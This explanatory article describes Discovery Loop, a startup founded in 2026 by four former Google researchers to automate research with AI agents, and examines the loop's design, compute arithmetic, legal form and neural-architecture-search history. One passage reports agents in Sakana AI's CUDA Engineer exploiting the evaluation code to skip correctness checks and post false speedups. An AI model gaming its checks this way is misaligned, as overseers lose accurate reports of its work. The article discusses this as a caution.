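# Discovery Loop's plan to automate research with AI

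## The company and its founders

Discovery Loop is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company that four former Google researchers, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, founded in August 2026. It is based in Palo Alto, California, and aims to build AI systems that carry out research. On its website, Discovery Loop describes research as a repeating cycle in which a scientist proposes an experiment, implements and runs it, examines the result and refines the approach. The company calls this cycle the experimental loop. People still do most of the work by hand, one round after another. The founders want software to carry out the whole cycle and run thousands of experiments at once, first in machine learning and later in other sciences and in engineering.

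The work would be done by agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions, such as writing and running a program, to reach a goal. An agent that runs thousands of experiments cannot ask a person to judge every result, so it needs an evaluator, which is a program, simulation or physical measurement that scores each result. The company therefore limits its ambition to "any learning loop with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering. The experiments also need compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, which a young company usually has to rent.

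Nearly everything the public knows about the plan comes from the founders. Dean announced the company in a thread on X. Jordan Jacobs of Radical Ventures, one of the two lead investors, later reprinted parts of the thread with slides from the founders' pitch to investors. Together, the thread and Jacobs's reprint are the fullest source for the first weeks. The founders also gave interviews to Wired and The New York Times, and Dean spoke at Stanford University. In December, Dean added a first progress report in *Our Seed Round* (2026). None of these sources is a technical paper or gives enough detail for an outsider to repeat an experiment.

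### From the announcement to the funding

The thread appeared on 5 August 2026. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade site about web search, collected Dean's posts from that day, including one in which he wrote that the next day would be his last at Google. He had worked there for 27 years, during which the company grew from 25 people to more than 190,000.

The new company had no staff or office yet, according to The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*, which drew on Steven Levy's Wired interview with all four founders. Dean told Wired that the idea had come together only in recent weeks, the Seattle technology site GeekWire reported. On 25 July, he appeared before 6,000 would-be founders at an event run by the startup investor Y Combinator, where an interviewer asked what areas startups should tackle. He announced the company eleven days later.

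Also on 5 August, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily running and the development of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note that Dean and Ghemawat were leaving to start a company, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. He did not mention Vinyals or Le, but The Next Web found all four names on Discovery Loop's website the same day.

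A Google spokesperson said the reshuffle and the departures were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), but many observers treated them as one event. Alphabet's shares fell by around 5 percent during the day. Investors were reacting to both pieces of news at once, so the fall is a poor measure of what the four founders were worth to Google.

Dean made his first public appearance as a founder on 7 August, in conversation with the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song at a Stanford symposium of the Asian American Scholar Forum. *Jeff Dean's Vision for AI* (Santos, 2026) summarises his advice there on choosing a research problem. Dean thinks a two-year problem is too safe, because it is ordinary engineering that anyone could work out, and a twenty-year problem offers no realistic place to start. He looks for problems that would take about five years, in which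 roughly five components already have solutions in sight and one or two remain unsolved. Discovery Loop is presumably working on a problem of this kind.

On 2 December Dean announced that the company had closed its $1.2 billion seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares to investors, and had grown from its four founders to a team of 43.

### What the four had built before

Dean and Ghemawat became known for software that lets thousands of ordinary computers work together. Their best-known system is MapReduce, which they described in a 2004 paper. A search company's calculations run on so many machines that some are bound to crash, and engineers could easily spend all their time dealing with crashes instead of data (London Review of Books, 2025). With MapReduce, a programmer writes only two short functions. Map turns each piece of the input into labelled values, and reduce combines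 all the values that share a label. To count the words on a billion web pages, map outputs every word with the number 1 attached, and reduce adds up the 1s for each word. The system automatically divides the pages among the machines, groups the values by label and reruns the work of any machine that fails.

Ghemawat was also the first author of the 2003 paper on the Google File System, which splits files into large chunks and stores copies of each chunk on several machines, so that no data is lost when a disk fails. A company that wants to run thousands of experiments at once will face the same failures, which these two founders have dealt with before.

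TensorFlow, which Google released to the public in 2015, did for neural networks some of what MapReduce had done for data. Dean told Song at Stanford, in a conversation that the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published in part as *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026), that a researcher should only have to describe a model and the software should work out how to run it on a hundred servers or five hundred graphics chips. He also had a second reason for releasing it, which was that papers described methods in words and never covered every detail, so two teams that rebuilt the same system from the same paper could get quite different performance. Shared code let other researchers check a result and build on it.

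Dean also told Song about two mistakes. Early versions of TensorFlow made users lay out a whole calculation before running any of it, which suited deployment but was unnatural for research. Google also opened a folder for outside contributions, which filled up with five or ten ways of doing the same thing until developers no longer knew which to use. The second mistake seems relevant to the new company, since agents can write redundant code much faster than volunteers.

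Vinyals joined Google in 2013, after what he called "a quick email exchange" with Dean. The following year he, Le and Ilya Sutskever published a paper on sequence-to-sequence models. One neural network compresses a sequence, such as an English sentence, into a list of numbers, and a second network uses that list to generate a new sequence, such as the sentence's French translation. The method helped move machine translation from hand-built components to a single system that learns from examples.

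He later co-led AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top rank of human players in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar learned first by imitating recorded human games, then by playing against other versions of itself and changing based on its wins and losses. Of Vinyals's projects, it looks most like an experimental loop, because the program tried something, got a score and adjusted. But a game of StarCraft has a clear winner and is easy to repeat, which is true of few experiments in medicine or materials.

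GeekWire describes Le as a co-founder of Google Brain, the deep-learning group that began in 2011. He was the first author of its widely reported 2012 paper, in which a large neural network learned to recognise cats from unlabelled YouTube images. The most direct precursor of Discovery Loop's first project is his work on neural architecture search, in which an algorithm tries out designs for a neural network and keeps those that score best. More recently, Le co-wrote and helped to supervise the Google system that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini 4* from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

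Dean and Vinyals then worked together on Gemini, whose models handle images, sound and video as well as text. Each describes himself as a co-lead in his online profile. Nolan reports that a third co-lead, Noam Shazeer, had already left for OpenAI. Developing a model of that size takes a long series of trial runs, in which researchers change one part of the design or the data and measure the effect. The founders know this work from experience and want to automate it first.

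Discovery Loop says the four include three of the most-cited researchers in AI and two of the most-cited in distributed systems, the field concerned with making many computers work together, but it gives no citation figures. It also claims "decades of close and impactful collaboration". Dean wrote in his thread that the collaboration spanned 14 to 30 years, so "decades" fits him and Ghemawat better than it fits the group.

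The same page lists more than twenty products and methods whose creation the founders say they led or pioneered, from Google Search to AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The list is generous in places. 华尔街见闻 names Vinyals as one of AlphaFold's main contributors, but the project's leaders were Hassabis and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for it. The founders' record would be remarkable even without AlphaFold. It shows that the four can build very large computer systems and train very large models, but only AlphaStar and architecture search offer much evidence on whether they can automate the judgment of a good scientist.

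### Why they left Google

Dean has given freedom and focus as reasons for working outside Google. He told The New York Times that outside a public company the founders could make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests", a remark Axios quotes in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. At Stanford, he discussed what he could do outside Google that he could not do inside it. Liu Jia's article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业* (刘, 2026), reports that he did not criticise Google and talked first about focus, saying that everyone in a small company can work toward the same goal without the distractions of a large organisation.

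He also said that only a giant such as Google used to own enough machines for large-scale machine-learning research, but a small team with enough money can now rent them from a cloud provider. He admitted that leaving was a little nerve-racking.

There had been a hint in June, when Dean addressed computer science graduates at the University of Washington, where he had earned his doctorate thirty years earlier. GeekWire later noted that his list of problems worth solving included "developing tools that accelerate scientific discovery and engineering." He also told the graduates that small groups can build software with an enormous effect on the world. Vinyals gave a more personal motive in his farewell note, quoted by The Next Web, saying that the man who had brought him to Google was now challenging him to take the next leap.

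When the founders left, Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. Several leading researchers had gone to rival laboratories, and some employees had publicly resigned over an agreement that lets the US military use Google's technology, as Axios reports. Dean cited none of these problems in his answer at Stanford or in the remarks to the Times that Axios and Fortune carried. Pichai reportedly met the founders several times to persuade them to stay, according to 刘. When that failed, Alphabet invested in the company and agreed to supply its cloud computing for at least the first year.

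That arrangement slightly complicates the case for independence. The founders no longer answer to Google's management, but for now they rely on Google's machines, and Alphabet owns part of the company. This does not affect Dean's argument about focus. His argument about financial freedom depends more on what the company's shareholders can demand, which depends on its legal form.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

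Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. It registered in Delaware, according to the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网) in *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026).

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may spend the company's money on doing good, but they must be able to justify it as ultimately serving the shareholders. The Delaware General Corporation Law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit in the charter. If Dean and the other directors turned down a profitable contract because it would slow work on, say, cheaper solar power, the law would protect that choice, which it might not do at an ordinary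 company.

The law also protects directors who favour profit. It does not specify how much weight they must give the public benefit or require them to put it first. A director meets the duty by making an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Few decisions would fail that test, and a board that favoured profit nearly every time could pass it as long as it had considered the alternatives.

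How much the public benefit requirement constrains the company depends largely on the charter's wording. The company's website and Dean's December post describe its mission as bringing the benefits of science and technology to the world faster, but neither quotes the charter. If the charter's wording is that broad, almost any successful research would satisfy it. Huxiu's summary of the Stanford talk links the company's legal status to sharing results, but the statute does not require a public benefit corporation to publish its findings, license them cheaply or let outsiders inspect its safety practices.

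The company must send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit. It need not publish the statement or have anyone check it unless its charter or bylaws require it to. Shareholders can also amend the charter to give up its public benefit status, which since a 2020 change in the law has taken only a simple majority of the voting shares.

Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of a private company's shares can sue its directors for failing to balance the interests properly. At Discovery Loop, these are the founders, the larger investors and anyone else whose combined holdings reach the threshold. A patient or scientist who thought the company had abandoned its purpose could not bring such a case.

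## How the automated experimental loop is meant to work

Discovery Loop has not published a design for its system. The most concrete picture of an experimental loop comes from work Dean and Ghemawat did at Google, which Dean described at Y Combinator's Startup School in July 2026. The two often tune the basic software libraries that Google's other programs rely on. Some of the data structures in these libraries are used in millions of processes, according to Huxiu's *从TPU到自我进化的Agent，Jeff Dean如何判断AI的下一步* (2026), so even tiny savings add up.

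An engineer who does this by hand starts with a microbenchmark, a short program that times many repetitions of one operation. The engineer changes the library's code, reruns the microbenchmark, checks how much of the cache (the small, fast memory next to the processor) the new version occupies, and then tries something else. Dean and Ghemawat wrote this routine as a "skill", a set of instructions an agent can follow. In *Google首席科学家Jeff Dean：AI已达初级工程师水平，推理硬件是下一个关键战场*, 张 describes the resulting loop as quite efficient. Neither article reports how much faster the libraries became or how many attempts failed.

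### From one proposal to the next

The agent starts with a goal, the library's code, its current benchmark times and a record of earlier attempts. It uses these to propose a change specific enough to test. For a table that looks up values by key, it might propose storing the keys more compactly so that more of them fit in the cache. At Google, Dean and Ghemawat had already laid out the method, so the agent only had to suggest edits. Discovery Loop wants its systems to do more of the planning. Dean predicted at Startup School that by 2027 machine-learning systems would split a problem into subproblems, experiment on each and combine the results into a better system. Discovery Loop says on its website that it will use frontier AI models (the most capable at the time), but it has not named them or said who will set the goals.

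The agent then implements the proposal as working code, which must still pass the library's tests. Dean thinks models are already good at translating software from one programming language into another, because the old program specifies exactly what the new one must do. A well-tested library provides much the same guidance. Research ideas are usually vaguer. "Make the model better at long documents", for example, leaves hundreds of choices open, and if the experiment fails, either the idea or the agent's implementation may be at fault. In December Dean wrote that the company's own tools give the company complete control over how experiments and code changes are made. He did not say whether a person reviews a change before it runs.

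Running the experiment requires the new code and some compute, and produces raw measurements such as times, memory use and error logs. A microbenchmark may finish in seconds, while training a model can take days. Dean said at Stanford that the right tools could cut an experiment from a day or a week to a minute or an hour, according to TMTPost's *Jeff Dean离职谷歌首次亮相回答：AI的下一个十年是什么*. One such tool is a neural network that approximates a slow simulation. At Startup School, Dean gave an example from quantum chemistry that ran 300,000 times faster than the original simulation and cut the screening of ten million molecular configurations from six months to a lunch break. But an approximation makes errors, and a search through ten million candidates will tend to pick out ones that the errors make look better than they are, so the best few should go through the slow simulation as well. Discovery Loop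 says it controls when and where its experiments run, but has not said how long a typical one takes or what it costs.

Next, an evaluator turns the measurements into a score, and the system decides whether to keep the change. In the library example, the agent compares the new time with the old one and checks cache use, because a version that fills the cache can do well in an isolated benchmark but slow down a real program that needs the cache for other things. Dean and Ghemawat knew from experience to check the cache, but a team entering a new field may not know which second measurement it needs. Discovery Loop has not published any of its evaluators, and it has not said how often it repeats a measurement or what happens when two measurements conflict.

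The last step uses the score and the record of the attempt to produce the next proposal. Long runs often go wrong here. Dean said agents tend to go off track after thirty or forty steps, partly because small deviations lead them into situations their training did not cover, where they make more mistakes. Even an agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time has only a 45 percent chance of completing forty steps if it never recovers from a mistake.

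Dean suggested two remedies. Developers could write skills that keep the agent on familiar kinds of work, or several agents could try different approaches while another model drops the failures. Three independent attempts, each with a 45 percent chance of success, give an 83 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The real gain would be smaller because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. The judging model also has to recognise the successful attempt. In a December post, Dean says the company can automatically improve its systems from what it observes in its experiments. He does not explain what the system keeps from failed experiments, or when a run stops and waits for a person.

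### Faster rounds and wider rounds

At Stanford, Dean imagined cutting a week-long iteration to an hour and running thousands of experiments in parallel, 刘 reports. If the machines never stopped, the shorter cycle would increase the number of rounds in a year from 52 to 8,760, or about 168 times as many. With 1,000 experiments in each hourly round, the annual total would be 8.76 million, compared with 52 at one experiment per week.

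That total overstates the gain, because none of the 1,000 experiments in a round can use another's result until the round ends. Suppose that storing keys compactly helps only after a change to the memory layout, and that a third edit depends on both. Finding the three one after another takes at least three rounds, which means three weeks in the old system and three hours in the new one. Running more experiments in parallel will not shorten that unless one of them happens to combine all three edits.

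Parallel runs are most useful when there are many independent edits to try and nobody knows which will work, but the returns diminish. If the true gains from different edits follow a bell curve, the best of 100 will be on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9.

The time people spend also limits the speed-up. Suppose a cycle takes 40 hours, of which people spend 4 choosing the question and checking the result, and machines could do the other 36. If the machine part becomes *s* times faster, the whole cycle becomes 40 / (4 + 36/*s*) times faster. Making the machines 10 times faster speeds up the cycle 5.3 times, and making them 100 times faster speeds it up 9.2 times. Even if the machine part took no time, the cycle would last 4 hours, so it can never become more than 10 times faster. Computer engineers call this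 limit Amdahl's law, and it also applies to chemical reactions and cell cultures that can't be sped up.

An hourly loop leaves people very little time to check each round. Someone who spent 15 minutes on each of the year's 8,760 rounds would work 2,190 hours, slightly more than a full-time job with no holidays. People could check less often, perhaps once every hundred rounds, or one person could supervise many loops. This lets each person cover more rounds, but a mistake can then spread through a hundred rounds before anyone notices it. Discovery Loop has not said how often its people will check.

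### Choosing which experiments to run

Even a well-funded company cannot afford every experiment its agents might propose. According to TMTPost's account of the Stanford talk, Dean proposes infrastructure that compares each experiment's expected value with the compute it would use, then decides where the next resources go. 刘, writing about the same talk, says the model makes this decision. Both accounts could be right, but the difference matters. A fixed rule is easy to inspect, while a model can consider what an experiment is about. However, if the same model proposed the experiment, it may repeat its own errors of judgment.

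Suppose two edits each take 10 units of compute to test. One has a 50 percent chance of saving 40 units, and the other has a 5 percent chance of saving 1,000. Their expected values, or average savings, are 20 and 50 units, so the second is the better use of compute even though it will fail 95 percent of the time. The calculation is easy given the probabilities, but in research these are mostly guesses.

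Successive halving, a textbook method, avoids some of the guessing by testing many candidates with little compute and giving more only to those that do well. Discovery Loop has not said whether it uses this method. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate designs for a neural network, and one unit of compute is enough for a very short training run. In the first round every design gets one unit, and the worse half drops out. The remaining 512 get two units each, the next 256 get four, and so on until the last two get 512 each and one wins. Each round uses 1,024 units, because the number of designs halves whenever the units per design double, so ten rounds use 10,240. Giving all 1,024 designs 512 units each would take 524,288, about 51 times as much. If each survivor can continue its earlier training instead of starting again, the total for successive halving falls to 5,632 units.

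The method relies on early results predicting later ones. Half the designs are dropped after 1/512 of the final budget, probably including any that learn slowly at first but would end up best. A company can guard against this by starting some searches with fewer designs and larger budgets, though this saves less computing. It can also keep a few randomly chosen designs that start poorly and see how often they recover. Discovery Loop will need a check of this kind because a radically new design may well start badly.

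### When the best score is wrong

A large search can produce an apparent winner even when none of its candidates is any good. Suppose agents make 1,000 edits to the library, none of which has any effect, and each timing varies by about 1 percent from run to run. The luckiest edit will look about 3.2 standard deviations better than average, or 3.2 percent faster. If the system accepts the luckiest edit from each of twenty such rounds and multiplies the gains together, its records will show a library that is almost 90 percent faster, even though its speed has not changed.

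The remedy is to test the winners again on fresh measurements. If the system runs each of the ten fastest edits ten more times, the error in each new average falls to about 0.3 percent. The chance that a particular useless edit still looks 1 percent faster is then less than one in a thousand. But if agents see the retest results in every round and adjust their proposals to them, the retest becomes part of the search, and useless edits can again pass by luck.

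Repeating a measurement does not correct a flaw in the evaluator. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of agents that rewrites the small programs, or kernels, that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The task closely resembles Dean and Ghemawat's, since the agents also change code, time it and try again. Sakana reported that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than before. Outside users who tested them found that some gains were not real, and one measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check. A search that keeps the highest-scoring kernels will keep a broken one if the evaluator accepts it, even without any intention to cheat.

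The flaw was in code, which an expert could read and repair within days. Models can also fit all their data and still get the underlying mechanism wrong, as Vafa and colleagues found in 2025 (cited in *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy, 2026). For example, a system that predicts which materials conduct well might have learned which laboratories publish good results. Fast feedback makes this worse, because the more candidates a loop tries, the more likely it is to find an error in its evaluator. The usual precautions are to prevent agents from accessing the evaluator's code, hold back some tests and have a person check any gain that seems too large. Discovery Loop has not publicly described any such precautions, and it will need new ones for every field it enters.

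### Where the ideas come from

The loop needs someone or something to propose ideas worth testing. Dean told Wired that AI models are not yet strong at this, and that people will develop ideas together with the company's early systems. This is a sensible plan, but it puts people back in the loop. If their part takes 4 of the loop's 40 hours, automating the rest can again make the loop at most 10 times faster.

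Dean had said something similar at Startup School, when the interviewer asked what would still be scarce once agents could write all the code. He chose taste, meaning knowing which problems to give the agents, and said models might not be good at it. He recommended practising by writing down what might matter over the next twelve months and checking the list at the end. In principle a machine could learn from this exercise too, since the outcome is roughly measurable, but it would complete only one round a year.

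Dean said at Stanford that he tells students to skim ten papers instead of reading one in detail, because they need to "connect important ideas that have not yet been connected" (Fortune, 2026). If good ideas mostly come from such connections, language models have an advantage, because they have been trained on far more papers than anyone could skim. Dean also hopes to train models that cover many sciences, while a human researcher usually reaches doctoral level in only a few.

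Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that the deepest scientific ideas do not arise this way and that large language models (LLMs) cannot have them. He argued this in *LLMs can't jump*, a January 2026 position paper that reports no experiment. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, as when an engineer uses the time for one lookup to calculate the time for a million. Induction finds a rule in many cases, for instance that fuller tables are slower. Abduction invents an explanation for a surprising result, for instance that an unexpectedly slow table might be competing with another program for the cache. Zahavy accepts that LLMs have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but he argues that they lack the mechanism for abduction.

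Zahavy's main example is Albert Einstein's theory of general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity had almost no known errors. The one anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Einstein instead imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration were the same phenomenon. Zahavy thinks a modern LLM could plausibly derive the rest of the theory from the right starting assumptions, but would not have found those assumptions itself, because Newton's theory already fitted the data and there was little error to reduce. He believes Einstein drew on physical sensation, and that AI would need a simulated world in which it can act and see what happens.

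This argument applies to Discovery Loop because a loop with an evaluator improves only what the evaluator measures. Zahavy makes a similar point about AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving algorithms, which he praises for optimising within a fixed framework. Liu suggests that Discovery Loop can avoid this problem because its models will learn from new experiments as well as from old texts. In Einstein's case, new experiments would have helped only if they were the right ones. Thousands more tests with falling weights would have confirmed Newton's theory, and a system would have needed some reason to look harder at Mercury's orbit or at starlight passing the Sun.

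The weakest part of Zahavy's argument is the claim that abduction needs something like a body. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) gives the counterexample of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts. Planck was working on a mathematical problem, and no bodily experience suggested the answer. This account is a little simplified, since Planck already had a formula that fitted the latest measurements and was trying to explain why it worked, but the objection holds. The paper also cites a reply to Zahavy, which notes that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations from quantum theory largely by deduction. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) offers another possible counterexample, but states that it does not credit current models with general scientific creativity.

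Balani and Panda do not conclude that LLMs can make the jump. They think that a system gives up a bad rule only when it faces a penalty for being wrong, and that an LLM with fixed weights faces none. An experimental loop adds some outside pressure, since a failed variant loses its compute however confident the model was. It is doubtful that this would satisfy them, because they ask for a physical penalty within the system that makes the error.

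In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested one part of the question by giving fourteen models small mathematical structures with a piece missing. In the simplest case, the natural completion is a single element, but the researchers added conditions that rule it out and leave one correct answer, which has three elements, two of which swap places. Across 13,300 answers with such conditions, the models gave the natural completion only once, and on the main set of problems three of them gave 159 correct answers out of 162. This is good evidence that LLMs can abandon an obvious answer when told that it is wrong. But the researchers supplied the conditions and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself that something was wrong.

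Laboratory evidence is harder to interpret. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still debated, because experiments have confirmed some predictions of AI systems such as Co-Scientist, which generates scientific hypotheses. It notes that these predictions were selected. Without knowing how many others failed, a reader cannot tell whether a system produces good ideas or just many of them.

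The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are a harder test of Zahavy's argument. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, rejecting something that much of the field took for granted. Unlike Shi and colleagues' models, it had not been told that the usual answer was wrong.

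Zahavy's claim can still be right if it is read narrowly. He expected AI to become good at proofs, he limits his proposal to the physical sciences, and mathematicians had already posed the questions that the AI answered. Yet he also writes that the need for an abductive jump is universal and that only the kind of simulation differs in mathematics. That is hard to reconcile with the autumn's results, since proving an old and famous conjecture usually takes new ideas. If LLMs can find such ideas in mathematics without a body, they may well find some in other fields too.

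These results are weaker evidence of how often the models succeed or how much help they need. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. *The Refutability Gap* (2026), published months before these proofs, warns that when researchers leave out failed attempts and records of their exchanges with a model, readers may overestimate the model and cannot tell where a discovery came from. A computer-checked proof is correct no matter how many attempts it took, but a company paying for every attempt needs to know how many there were.

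The more important difference for Discovery Loop is that mathematicians had stated these problems exactly, and Lean could check an answer without error. Much machine-learning research comes fairly close to this. An agent trying to reach the same accuracy with less compute has a clear target and a score that is reliable after a few repeated runs. An agent trying to explain why a disease progresses faster in some patients would first have to work out what to measure.

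## Why it starts with machine-learning research

An agent that studies machine learning can complete a whole experiment inside a data centre. It edits a training program, runs it and gets a score that measures, for example, how well the new model predicts text it has not seen before. Nobody has to grow cells or build a prototype, and repeating the experiment takes only more compute.

Dean gave a slightly different reason. In the launch thread that Jacobs and Dean reprinted, he wrote that the founders would be "our own first customers" because this would give them rapid feedback. Discovery Loop plans to use its automated research to improve its technology before moving into other fields. If its agents find a way to train models with less compute, the company's next experiments will need less compute too. Suppose each improvement cuts the compute an experiment needs by 10 percent. After ten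 improvements, an experiment would need 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of the original compute, so the company could run almost three times as many experiments with the same amount.

This is a modest form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. The arithmetic holds only if the savings multiply and the tenth improvement is as easy to find as the first. The savings won't multiply if two changes remove the same waste.

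Being its own first customer also means the company doesn't have to persuade a sceptical outsider to try an unfinished product. If a supposed gain turns out to be false, the company's own training runs will suffer. The risk is that the agents become very good at improving one company's code but not anyone else's. An outside customer will have different software, different data and less patience with faults that the developers know how to work around.

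### Four kinds of experiment

At Stanford, Dean traced the idea behind the company to neural architecture search. According to 刘, he said such methods had found designs more efficient than the standard Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. The article extends the idea from a model's architecture to the choice of data, the design of evaluations and the training algorithm, each of which could have its own loop. It does not quote Dean on those three, so the reporter may have added some of them.

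An architecture experiment changes what the network computes. An agent might double the number of layers and make each one narrower. It would then train the old and new designs on the same data with the same compute and compare their errors on held-out text.

In a data experiment, the agent changes the training text and keeps the architecture fixed. It might raise the share of computer code from 10 to 20 percent. The extra code replaces other text, so the evaluator has to test many abilities, including ones unrelated to programming. The evaluator also has to catch training text that contains the test questions, which would raise the score without improving the model.

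Experiments on the training algorithm change the rule that adjusts a model's weights as it learns. A natural way to score a new algorithm is by the compute it needs to reach a given error. To compare it fairly with an existing one, the agent must tune both with equal care, because even a good algorithm does badly when its adjustments are too large or too small.

Evaluations are probably the hardest to automate, because the agent changes the measure itself. The agent could give a proposed test to twenty existing models and check whether repeated runs rank them in the same order, and whether that order matches how useful people find them. Someone has to supply the data on usefulness, because without it an agent could do well by writing a consistent test that measures nothing of interest.

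The four loops also affect one another, since a training algorithm that suits one architecture may fail with another. A company that runs the loops separately will miss changes that work only together. It can't try every combination either, because even 100 options in each loop would give 100 million combinations.

### The first architecture searches

Le helped to start this line of research at Google Brain. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le trained one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller was small, with two layers of 35 units. It described an image-recognition network one choice at a time, and each choice depended on the earlier ones. For every layer, it chose the height and width of the filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image) from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and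 64. That gives 64 options per layer, so a 15-layer network has about 10²⁷ possible designs, without counting the different ways to connect the layers.

The system then built each design and trained it for 50 passes through 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. It measured accuracy on 5,000 other images. The reward was the cube of the best accuracy from the last five passes. Cubing widens the differences between good designs. For example, it turns the 0.010 gap between accuracies of 0.94 and 0.95 into a gap of about 0.027.

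The controller learned from these rewards by a method called REINFORCE, which changes its weights θ in proportion to

(1/*m*) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(*a*ₜ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁; θ) × (*R*ₖ − *b*)

Here *m* is the number of designs in a batch, *a*ₜ is the *t*-th choice in a design, *R*ₖ is the reward of design *k*, and *b* is a running average of earlier results. The term with ∇ is the direction to move the weights to make a choice more likely. The last bracket is positive if a design beats the average, which makes all its choices more likely, and negative if it does worse, which makes them all less likely. A poor filter size in an otherwise good network therefore becomes more likely, but it will also turn up in bad networks, and over thousands of designs the errors tend to cancel.

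Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller, each testing eight designs at a time, on 800 graphics chips. They tried 12,800 designs, equivalent to about 16 rounds of 800. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) reports that the search took three to four weeks. At the same speed per chip, a single chip would have needed 46 to 61 years.

The final network misclassified 3.65 percent of the test images. The best human design of a similar kind misclassified 3.74 percent and ran slightly slower, though a more refined version of it reached 3.46 percent. The researchers did part of the work on the final network themselves. The controller's simplest search, which left out some standard kinds of layer, produced a network with a 5.50 percent error. The error fell to 4.47 percent after the researchers allowed pooling layers, which shrink the image, at two fixed positions and had the controller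 design layers in blocks of three. It fell to 3.65 percent only after they added 40 filters to every layer.

They also used the method to design a cell for recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. The controller could try 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells. The best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4 on a standard language test, 3.6 lower than the previous record. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model's prediction is split between, so lower is better. When they put the cell into Google's translation system without retuning anything, translations improved by 0.5 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations.

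This was a success, but it soon became obsolete. In 2017 other researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, which has no recurrent cell, and it replaced recurrent networks in most language work. A search can find only designs within the space that people define for it, so Zoph and Le's controller, which could produce only recurrent cells, could not have found the Transformer.

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Le and Liang, 2019) then extended the search to variants of the Transformer, using evolution instead of a controller. The program kept a population of designs, copied the better ones with random changes and trained the copies. The first population included the Transformer, so the search began from a good human design. Fully training every candidate on English-to-German translation would have taken too much computation, so the program gave more training only to those that passed a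 series of performance thresholds.

The evolved design scored 29.8 BLEU. A smaller version matched the original large Transformer with 37.6 percent fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and a version with 7 million parameters beat the Transformer by 0.7 BLEU. This appears to be the result Dean recalled at Stanford. The search used 200 of Google's own AI chips and cost up to $150,000, according to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021). That paper introduced a method that used eight graphics chips and cost about $1,250 per search, and its design did slightly better than the evolved one in three of four runs.

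### Whether the search method mattered

Le's early results did not show how much of the networks' performance came from the search method. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) drew designs at random, began training them and stopped the weak ones early. Their best network had a 2.85 percent error on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 2.89 percent for ENAS. Le and Dean had co-written the ENAS paper, which presented a successor to Zoph and Le's method that needed much less computation. On the language test, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4 and ENAS 56.3. A newer method, DARTS, still beat this simple form of random search, though by less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

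Li and Talwalkar then let all the random designs share one set of weights, so the program did not have to train each from scratch. This version set a record for architecture search on the language test and came close to DARTS on the images. They also looked at twelve recent papers from leading conferences and found that none gave enough material to reproduce its result exactly. All of them left out the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), and several supplied no code.

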